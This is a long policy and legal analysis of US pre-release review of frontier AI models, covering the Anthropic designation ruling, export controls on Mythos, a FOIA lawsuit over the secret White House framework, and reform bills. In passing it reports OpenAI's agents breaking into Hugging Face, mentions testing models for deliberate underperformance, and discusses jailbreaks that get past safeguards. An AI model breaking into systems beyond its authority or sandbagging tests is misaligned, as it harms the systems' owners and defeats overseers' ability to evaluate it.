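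The government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions. Its main argument was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic testified that it can't access a model once the department has deployed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. If officials had shown Anthropic the memo first, the company could have corrected the mistake. They also couldn't claim the memo had to stay secret, because they later filed the entire record on the court's public docket. The day after the department completed the designation, Emil Michael, who wrote the memo, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

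The ruling may not be final. After Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March, Michael indicated that the Pentagon would appeal, and a separate challenge was pending in Washington (CNN, 2026). *US judge’s forceful rejection of Anthropic risk designation not courts' final word* (Whitford, 2026) reported the day after the August decision that related litigation was still pending and further appeals were possible.

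Lin did not rule on the export controls. Some critics suspect the controls were part of the same feud, and Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth publicly celebrated them. But the evidence of retaliation is weaker for June than for February. A company with a large stake in Anthropic raised the alarm, other companies called too, and Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days. Lin could test the February decision because the government had to produce its reasons, but no court has examined the government's reasons for the June directive in the same way.

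### How voluntary the review is

Officials can make a reasonable case for their decision. They had a warning from a credible company about a product already in public use, and the process that might have handled it was still unfinished. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a transparent process set out in statute.

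The emergency argument is a weaker defense of the directive's scope. Shutting off Mythos also cut off people who were using it to repair software, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Anthropic warned that no developer could release a model if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to withdraw it, because every model's safeguards are vulnerable to some technique.

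Critics see a lasting effect on the voluntary framework. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the directive the mandatory preclearance that the order had disclaimed, with even less process. A person familiar with the events told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that developers know they could face legal and financial trouble if they release a model without the government's approval.

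The settlement with Anthropic supports this argument better than OpenAI's launch does. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick noted that the company had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. On June 30, the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers and a significant amount of computing power for government research. It made these promises while it needed the government's permission to sell its two best products, although some of them continued earlier cooperation and Anthropic presented them all as its own choice.

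The episode also gives developers a reason to doubt that cooperation will protect them. Anthropic let the government test Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch and still lost the model three days after launch. A company could conclude that it should volunteer for everything, or that volunteering doesn't help it.

Many voluntary schemes are backed by a compulsory power and can still be genuine. Companies can plan for the use of that power if they know what triggers it. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce could publish a control listing the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would at least know which models were covered. The June 30 letter lifted the restrictions on two models without creating any such rule for later ones.

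## The lawsuit over the White House framework: who can check unpublished criteria

By August 2026 the government had written rules for reviewing new models, known as the voluntary framework, but wouldn't publish them. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government in the United States, is suing for them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The case, *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, has not yet made the rules public, but it has produced an informative list of what the government is withholding.

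### What Protect Democracy asked for

On August 7 Protect Democracy sent the same request to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. In *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the group asked for the terms, the companies involved and the legal authority for each of two programs, the framework and GOLD EAGLE. GOLD EAGLE is a clearinghouse that the government launched on July 14, under a different section of the order, to let AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the repair of software flaws.

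In its complaint, Protect Democracy states that it seeks no classified information and that the benchmark and thresholds "are not the subject of these requests". The NSA isn't a defendant. Even a complete victory would therefore leave the tasks, the scoring rule and the threshold secret, though it would reveal how a developer submits a model, what the government may do with it, and how officials choose trusted partners.

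The partners' names matter to the group partly because it worries that political donors could get better treatment. In its request, it cites a Wall Street Journal report on President Trump's close interest in corporate donations. The group offers no evidence that any donor has received better treatment, but outsiders can't rule it out without the names.

An agency normally has 20 business days to answer a records request and ten calendar days to decide whether to speed it up. ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for the records. The main document was seven pages long and was a week old when the request arrived. The science office asked the group to deliver its request another way, and the other two agencies didn't reply in time.

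Protect Democracy sued on September 1 in the federal district court in Washington. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order that would have required the government to produce the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the records would soon be stale, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and each one passes through rules that outsiders cannot examine in time. Judges of the same court have set deadlines for this reason before, including for records about the census and warrantless wiretapping. The group also pointed to people who had to act without seeing the rules. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists a declaration from Josh Becker, a state senator in California, where legislators were working on their own AI standards.

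In a joint report to the court on September 15, the group dropped its request for a list of the developers taking part in the framework. It still wanted the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received, documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs.

### The October 30 refusal

The government answered on October 30 in a letter on behalf of all four defendants. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* presents this as a refusal despite the September agreement. But if the two sides had agreed only on what to search for, the government could still claim exemptions for whatever it found.

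The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The name comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), in which a law professor sought government reports on how agencies managed their staff. The appeals court in Washington reasoned that a requester can't argue about a document without knowing what it is, and that a judge shouldn't have to sort through documents without help from an opposing side. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index in detail.

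| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying cleared trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Officials began sending the messages in the last row on June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and Commerce's partial restoration of Mythos 5. According to Bot Mutiny, the index describes these partners as cleared for early access to "a covered model", although the threshold for covering a model wasn't due until August 1. Perhaps officials applied the label afterwards, when they drew up the index. Otherwise they were treating models as covered before the deadline for the test meant to decide which models were covered.

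The government also said that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received for national security purposes. This statement is better evidence that officials reviewed developers' customers than an anonymous leak would be, and it is consistent with the report that they approved OpenAI's customers one by one.

The government cites a draft of the executive order as the record of the legal basis for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The draft includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on the law. It dates from three days after Trump called off the first signing, when neither the framework nor GOLD EAGLE existed yet. Either nobody wrote a later analysis, or the search missed it. The index also has no entry described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, though companies had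 presumably received some.

### How well the exemptions fit

The government can withhold a record if even one exemption is valid, so Protect Democracy has to defeat all three that the government claims for the framework.

**Exemption 5** protects internal government documents that a court would also let an agency withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit. The government invokes it for presidential communications, deliberations before a decision, and lawyers' confidential advice. All three grounds fit the May draft, since Trump had not yet signed an order and lawyers were discussing it. They fit the framework much less well. The White House told reporters that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials then went through it with companies, which are not part of the government. The best evidence that the framework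 was unfinished is that Forlini (2026) described the meeting with companies as a review of the "current draft".

**Exemption 3** covers information that another statute protects. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to report cyber threats by keeping their reports out of public records. The Act protects signs of a threat, and defensive measures against it, that someone has shared with the government. Review procedures that the government wrote are hard to describe as either. A customer list isn't an obvious fit, and the government would have to explain why it qualifies.

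**Exemption 4** protects confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. It best fits the messages about partners, because companies usually keep their customer lists private. But the choice of which customers to clear was partly the government's own decision, rather than information it obtained from a company. The messages may also contain instructions or conditions that would reveal nothing about a customer once the names were blacked out.

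Agencies must release such harmless parts unless they are "inextricably intertwined" with the exempt part, a usual rule that the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado has restated. The government maintains that none of the 60 pages contains anything it could reasonably separate. That claim needs more explanation for the 46 pages of correspondence than Bot Mutiny's account of the index provides.

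### Unclassified in August, exempt in October

Exemption 1 is the most important because judges are most reluctant to overrule the government on national security. By claiming it, the government is saying that at least part of the framework's text is classified.

On August 3, three days after the date on the document, a White House official implied that the framework wasn't classified. Protect Democracy relies on that remark and on the wording of Executive Order 14409, which uses "classified" to describe the benchmarking process, not the framework.

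There are several ways to reconcile the two positions. The official, who spoke anonymously, may have been careless, or someone may have classified the text later. The Obama administration's order on classification permits this even after a records request, but only document by document and with the personal involvement or direction of the agency's head, deputy head or designated senior official. If someone did classify the text later, there should be a record of who did it and when.

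A third possibility is that only a few passages are classified, perhaps because they refer to the threshold. In that case, the government should be able to release most of the seven pages. The classification order requires officials to mark which portions of a document are classified, so separating them shouldn't take long.

According to Bot Mutiny, the government wrote in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". "Grave damage" matches none of the three levels of harm in the classification order. The letter may be loosely worded, but a judge could reasonably ask which level applies.

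The August remark probably won't defeat Exemption 1 by itself. Courts generally hold that the government gives up the exemption only if it has officially made the same specific information public, and an anonymous comment about a document doesn't disclose its contents. A private briefing doesn't count as publication either. But the remark gives a judge a reason to look more closely. If the text was already classified on August 4, officials would have to explain how they could discuss it with company staff, unless those staff held clearances and had a need to know.

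FOIA allows the judge to read the seven pages in private, which would settle much of this in an afternoon. Judges often start by asking the agency for a fuller explanation instead, and that can be slow. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* describes a case about a 1962 raid in the Philippines that began in 2020 and got its first major ruling in September 2024. The court largely rejected the CIA's arguments, but it ordered the agency to process the records again and justify any remaining redactions in an updated index. A second round of motions followed. The delay was tolerable because the raid was so old, but a framework for reviewing AI models could go through several revisions in that time.

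Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6.

### The argument from working law

The strongest legal argument against applying Exemption 5 comes from *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). The general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board decided which complaints of unfair labor practices would go forward, and explained the decisions in internal memos that Sears sought. The Supreme Court held that Exemption 5 did not protect memos that closed a case, because they explained a final decision. It did protect memos that sent a case forward, because the Board's lawyers still had to argue those cases. An agency can therefore keep its debates private but not its "working law", the rules and reasons by which it decides.

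Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed a separate request for the framework on much the same theory. "Final agency decisions like this are textbook public records," he told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. He added that ONCD and the other agencies don't have executive privilege, but a document in an agency's files can still be a protected communication with the president. Even so, in *Center for Effective Government v. State Department* (2013), a federal district judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign development, which the government had circulated well beyond the president's close advisers as policy to follow. A finished framework that officials have reviewed with companies looks similar, provided it really is unclassified.

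The government can reply that the framework is voluntary and developers can ignore it, unlike a memo closing a labor case, which ended someone's complaint. On this view, the framework is an offer of cooperation, and calling it law of any kind is an exaggeration.

That reply considers only the developers, but the framework presumably also guides officials when they decide who reviews a model and which organizations get it early. Those decisions affect people who never volunteered, such as a software company whose competitor gets early access. FOIA also requires agencies to make public their general policy statements and the staff instructions that affect outsiders, even if these bind no one, unless an exemption applies. The working-law argument is therefore fairly strong even if every developer is free to say no.

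A more serious limit is that the working-law argument can overcome only Exemption 5, so Protect Democracy could win it and still receive no records. A rule can be an agency's working law and also be properly classified. The government's decisions to clear particular partners resemble the closed cases in *Sears* more than the framework does, but it has withheld those decisions under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, without relying on Exemption 5.

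### Who can check the framework and the test

#### Developers

The companies under review can see the most. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those at the August 4 meeting, according to Fortune (2026), and the order lets officials share assessments with developers. A developer knows its own model well enough to notice an implausible result. But it can't see how the government treated a rival's model, so it can't show that officials applied the threshold unevenly.

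A company that disagrees with a designation can argue privately, and it may have a right to notice and a hearing if the government takes something away from it. But it is unlikely to criticize officials publicly if it needs their goodwill for its next release.

Large developers may also benefit from the secrecy. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent the White House a letter asking it to publish the framework. According to The Next Web, they argue that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs while everyone else works without knowing the criteria. Developers who know the rules have an advantage over those who don't, so the public can't rely on them to defend its interest in seeing the rules.

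#### Congress and its auditors

Members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, and cleared staff can help them interpret it. A committee could ask for the test's tasks, the threshold and every score, and check whether anyone changed the threshold after seeing a result. It could also use its power over spending and legislation. GOLD EAGLE depends on legal protections in the 2015 information-sharing law, which were due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended them. A senior official acknowledged at the launch that without them "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Congress could have demanded the terms of the program in return for an extension.

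The obstacles for Congress are mostly political. The executive order doesn't require a report to Congress, and individual members can send letters but usually need a committee majority to issue a subpoena. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still asking for the framework in October. A classified briefing would help them less than a public document, since they couldn't repeat what they had learned or ask outside experts whether it made sense.

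The order doesn't mention the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, criticized this omission in Tech Policy Press. Statutes already let GAO examine how agencies run their programs, so the order doesn't need to mention it. GAO is well suited to checking, for example, whether officials kept records of each test and followed their own procedures. But it can't go to court for records on activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Because the NSA director makes the decisions, the administration might try to put the test in that category.

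#### Courts

A judge in a records case can read the framework and order its release, but has no power to decide whether it is any good. To challenge a designation itself, a company would normally use the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that lets people sue over unlawful or arbitrary agency decisions. Several features of the order make such a suit difficult:

- The Act applies to agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president isn't one. A company could sue over a decision by the NSA director but not, under this Act, over one that Trump made himself.
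- Agencies can skip public notice and comment for rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. The government would probably argue that a cyber test run by the Defense Department qualifies. This exception removes the public's chance to comment, but it doesn't by itself prevent a court from reviewing a decision.
- A court generally reviews only final decisions with legal consequences. If a designation merely invites a developer to cooperate, it may have none.
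- The judge needs a standard to apply. Congress hasn't set one for covered models, and the order's own standard is a secret number.

Protect Democracy states the difficulty in its complaint: "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." Someone left off the list of trusted partners may not know that officials made a decision.

#### Independent researchers

Researchers can test a model once it is on sale and may be able to show that it is dangerous, but they can't show that the government's test missed the danger. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders can't verify the process through independent scholarship and don't know who the evaluators are.

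After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company and outside investigators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy argues that researchers working on that kind of failure can't tell whether the government's review tests for it, or whether their remedies conflict with what officials want.

External safety auditors may soon provide a different kind of outside check. On December 3, the chairs of Trump's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines under a nonbinding accord, including one at the end of the month for hiring the auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The auditors would presumably examine the companies, and unless their terms say otherwise, they will have no more access to the NSA's benchmark than anyone else.

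#### The public

Everyone else can read the order, the leaks and the index from the lawsuit. That includes allied governments, which Axios noted don't know whether they can become trusted partners. Anyone can ask the administration to explain itself, as the coalition did in September, but a records request is the only formal tool available to any member of the public.

Hickok thinks even that is missing. Two weeks after Trump signed the order, she wrote that it left "no ability to acquire information through freedom of information requests" about the benchmark's criteria or results. This is legally wrong, because only Congress can create an exemption from FOIA, and the order doesn't include a provision that would do so. Anyone may ask the NSA for its threshold, and the agency has to give a lawful reason if it refuses. Requests that fail can still produce information. Without Protect Democracy's,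 the public wouldn't know the framework's title, date or length, or that officials were clearing partners in June.

Hickok's claim is probably right as a prediction about the benchmark. If officials have properly classified the criteria and results, Exemption 1 covers them, and an outsider has little evidence to show that the classification is improper. The executive branch has no power to create an exemption, but it can get nearly the same result by classifying the material. The main difference is that a judge can review the classification.

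Regardless of classification, FOIA doesn't cover the president or White House staff whose only job is to advise him. ONCD has proposed its own FOIA rules, so it seems to accept that the law applies to it, but other White House bodies may not. Law360's *High Court To Consider DOGE FOIA Dispute* reports that the Supreme Court will review a ruling that allowed limited fact-finding on whether the Department of Government Efficiency is an agency under FOIA. If officials moved decisions about AI models to a purely advisory office, FOIA might not cover the records of those decisions.

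A 1959 law specific to the NSA also lets the agency withhold information about its activities, whether or not the information is classified. After Chinese hackers attacked Google in 2010, a privacy group requested records of the NSA's dealings with the company. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. NSA* (2012), the appeals court in Washington let the agency refuse even to confirm that the records existed. Even if officials declassified the whole AI benchmark, the NSA could still try to use the same law to keep it from the public.

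## Published thresholds and proposed reforms

Governments have published thresholds for advanced AI before, including the United States in 2023 and the European Union in 2024. Both based their thresholds on the amount of computing used to train a model, not on its test scores.

### The 2023 US order

President Joe Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14110, 2023) required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. It defined those models by capability, as large models that performed well, or could "easily" be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of its examples was finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. A model counted even if its developer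 sold it with safeguards, a point that Executive Order 14409 leaves open.

A developer couldn't tell from that wording alone whether it had to report, so the order also set a numerical threshold. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Commerce had to update the conditions regularly, in consultation with other departments. Officials could therefore change this threshold too, but every developer would have seen the new one.

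Commerce proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. Because the threshold had been set by executive order, Trump could remove it simply by rescinding the order, which he did on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office.

### The European threshold

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model falls into this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do once training has used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the 2023 US figure. The count includes operations used for fine-tuning and for producing artificial training data.

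A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply, but the provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

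- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model
- the size or quality of the training data
- the computing used for training, or a stand-in such as its cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how independently the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
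- the number of registered end users.

The Annex gives these criteria no weights, so the Commission has a good deal of discretion, but providers know which facts to argue about. Six months after the Commission designates a model under them, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. These waits are long if cyber capabilities double in less than five months.

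The Commission can change the 10^25 figure or the Annex through a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament or the member governments can block within three months. This means the Commission can't quietly change the threshold after seeing a particular model's results.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The list must identify the models but need not include their test scores.

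### Computing or capability

A developer can calculate before training starts whether a planned model will cross a compute threshold, whereas a capability test can only be run once a model exists. Outsiders can do the calculation too if the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data.

Meta published both for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total was about

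6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The computing power used to train Llama 3.1 was nearly four times the EU threshold and less than 40 percent of the 2023 US one. If a government had instead based its threshold on the AI Security Institute's expert hacking puzzles, the model would presumably have scored zero and stayed below any threshold, because it came out well before any model could complete one. The computing figure is a poor guide to how well the model can attack a network, but the EU could still be right to treat it as a systemic risk, because that category covers more than hacking.

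For security officials, it is worse when a capable model stays under the compute thresholds. A hypothetical newer model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would use about 7.2 × 10^24 operations in its main training run. If further training on hacking tasks added little to that total, the model would stay under both compute thresholds, but it could still score 60 percent on a cyber benchmark with a threshold of 50. Such cases become more likely as developers find more efficient training methods. Giving a finished model more time to reason can also raise its score without adding to its training compute.

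A capability test would catch that model unless poor test conditions lowered its score to 45, and outsiders would need to know the conditions to notice the mistake. Compute totals leave less room for such choices, but they aren't always public either. Many developers of closed models don't publish the figures needed to calculate them, and an outside estimate is of little use when a model is close to the threshold.

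A government can also use computing to decide which models to test and the test to decide which are dangerous. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would do this. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to submit models above a compute threshold to an Energy Department testing program before putting them on the market. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the threshold as 10^26 operations. This would make clear which models have to be tested, but the small hacking model would fall below the threshold. To test such models, a government would need a lower compute threshold or a power like the Commission's to call in individual models.

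### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061) on July 21. It would require a developer to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) calls this a "mandatory secure testing environment".

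However, the bill would make only the access mandatory. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the developer could release the model after 21 days even if the NSA hadn't finished testing, and wouldn't have to fix anything the agency found. The bill would therefore delay a launch by at most three weeks, and not at all if the developer handed over the model while still preparing to sell it.

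The access would include the model's weights and the software needed to run it, which is enough to train a copy of the model to check for deliberate underperformance. But the government would also have to protect its copy of the developer's most valuable asset. The Congressional Research Service warned of a similar risk under the current order: collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

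#### Who would set the threshold

The bill's definition of a frontier model closely follows the 2023 order's but omits the minimum size and the word "easily". That makes it broader, since with enough work someone could modify many models to do something dangerous. It also has no exemption for open-weight models, unlike the reported White House framework.

A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would make the definition measurable by developing a process for deciding which capabilities meet it. NIST, Commerce, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would each choose one or more members. The commerce secretary would add outside experts, some from AI developers and some with no ties to them. Members would need Top Secret clearances and decide by majority vote.

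This would largely address the objection that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. The Board would set the threshold, and each developer would have to judge whether its model reached it. The NSA would test the model, NIST would look for violations, and the attorney general would enforce the law.

The Board's independence is less secure. The bill doesn't fix the number of seats, so a commerce secretary could appoint enough outsiders to control the vote. The secretary could also remove a member by deciding that the person shouldn't see classified information. Members from AI companies would help set a threshold for their employers' models. They would have to disclose their jobs publicly and sit out votes that directly and materially benefit their employers, but almost any vote on the threshold affects every large developer.

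#### What outsiders would see

The Board would have to announce its meetings and keep minutes. But the commerce secretary could close any session about classified information, software flaws, trade secrets or anything else exempt from a records request, so most of the substantive discussions could be closed. The bill doesn't require the Board to publish its evaluations or the threshold.

NIST would keep a registry of frontier models, which King & Spalding reads as a public one. If so, people would know which models the law covers, but not their scores. NIST would also write rules for developers to contest having to register, but the bill has no procedure for disputing the NSA's test results.

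The NSA would also have to open a secure test-bed to outside researchers and to companies that run or supply critical infrastructure. Researchers could test models before release and publish their findings, except where the NSA needed to protect classified or proprietary information. This could give the public independent scores to compare with the government's conclusions, but the NSA director would write the terms of use and so decide how much the researchers could publish.

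#### Gaps in the draft

The requirement to give access has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. The commerce secretary would have 90 days to set up the Board, and the Board would have no deadline for its evaluations. Until it finished them, developers would have only the broad definition to go by.

A developer in breach would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over, then face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. That is a small sum for a large developer; Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would impose at least $1 million a day. The draft's fine would run for as long as the model was on sale without the NSA's security guidance. That guidance is supposed to be voluntary, but a company in breach would need it to stop the fine, and the NSA would control when it arrived. The draft also directs the NSA to use resources provided under Biden's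 order, which Trump had rescinded 18 months earlier.

### Outside assessors and published partner criteria

In October, the Federation of American Scientists proposed keeping the current order but changing how agencies carry it out. It called for independent assessment of the government's evaluations and public criteria for trusted partners.

#### Who would check the test

The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. Universities, nonprofits or companies run these centers for the government under long-term agreements. The Federation suggests four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity.

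The Federation argues that these centers have no stake in a designation, because their agreements restrict outside work and they don't rely on developers' money. That makes them independent of the companies but not of the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, each center must have a long-term strategic relationship with its sponsoring agency. The Defense Department sponsors all four of the Federation's candidates, and the NSA itself sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. If officials picked that center, the NSA would pay for the review of its own test. The 1993 Skipjack panel had a milder version of this problem because one member worked at Sandia, another federally funded center.

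Assessors with such ties could still point out a faulty grading script or an overly narrow margin of error without much risk to their contracts. They would find it harder to tell a sponsor that it had moved the threshold to suit a favored company. Choosing a center that another department sponsors would help, as would sending the assessors' reports to the congressional intelligence committees. The agencies would still make the final decision under the proposal, so if the committees did not receive the reports, the agencies could ignore a critical one without anyone outside knowing.

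The Federation compares its plan to FedRAMP, the program for approving cloud services for federal use. Outside assessors examine a service, and officials then decide whether to authorize it. But FedRAMP's assessors work from published security requirements, so a rejected company can see which ones it failed to meet. Assessors using the classified benchmark would work from a standard the public couldn't read.

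#### Cost and delay

The Federation acknowledges that an extra step takes time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centers already have contracts, staff and facilities. The computing for even a second run of several hundred long attempts would cost little by government standards, though staff would cost extra.

Time is the bigger difficulty, because a second full test could use up much of the 30-day access period. The assessors could reduce the delay by reviewing the tasks, scoring rule and threshold before any model arrived, and then checking only results close to the threshold. The early review would also let them record the threshold, so that a later change would be easy to spot. They would need to repeat the review whenever the agencies changed the benchmark.

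#### Who would qualify as a trusted partner

Under the second part, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be "function-based", which presumably means they would depend on what an organization does, such as running a power grid or maintaining widely used software. A company left off the list could then check whether it seemed to qualify.

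This is the easiest of the reforms, and it need not delay any model. Officials would still have considerable freedom to choose among organizations, because thousands might meet a criterion such as "operates critical infrastructure". Requiring officials to give rejected applicants a reason would limit that freedom further.

Neither Warner nor the Federation would require the government to publish the test itself.

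| Proposal | Tasks | Method | Threshold | Results | Left to officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.5061 | No duty to publish | Cleared Board members develop it, partly in meetings that officials can close | The Board sets it, with no duty to publish | A registry of covered models; security guidance for developers; some researchers' findings | Who sits on the Board, what it discusses in private, what researchers may publish |
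| Outside assessors | Open to cleared assessors | Open to cleared assessors | Open to cleared assessors | Open to cleared assessors, as far as their review requires | Which centers to use, and every final decision |
| Partner criteria | No change | No change | No change | No change | Which qualifying organizations get access |

### Newer proposals in Congress

Two days after Warner introduced his bill, a bipartisan group in the House proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the bill's requirements would increase with the size of the developer and would include independent audits. Under the bill's text, licensed outside organizations would assess how the largest developers manage risk (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

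Those audits would examine the companies, not the NSA's benchmark, so they would give no access to any of the four parts of the government's test. But the Federation could add one of the bill's safeguards to its own plan. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry they audit. It could also report on whether research centers were still independent of the agencies that sponsor them. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation proposed a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers would no longer choose who checks their safety claims.

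Senate negotiators considered going further than Warner. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported on September 11 that their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models, with a role for the federal courts. Officials would have more power than under S.5061, but they might have to justify using it to a judge, who could ask for the score, the threshold and the conditions of the test. This could protect developers better than a voluntary review with no appeal.

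In a September 16 letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked for binding government standards and independent, transparent evaluations. AI companies have instead suggested that an industry body oversee safety standards, much as brokers' own regulator does on Wall Street. King & Spalding notes reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the companies. An industry body could publish its tests, but the companies under review would help set the threshold.

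None of the legislation was close to passing in the autumn. In late August a Democratic member of the House was still pushing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The Senate talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On October 7 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

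King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. Bills that haven't passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The administration could appoint assessors and publish partner criteria, as the Federation proposes, without a new law.
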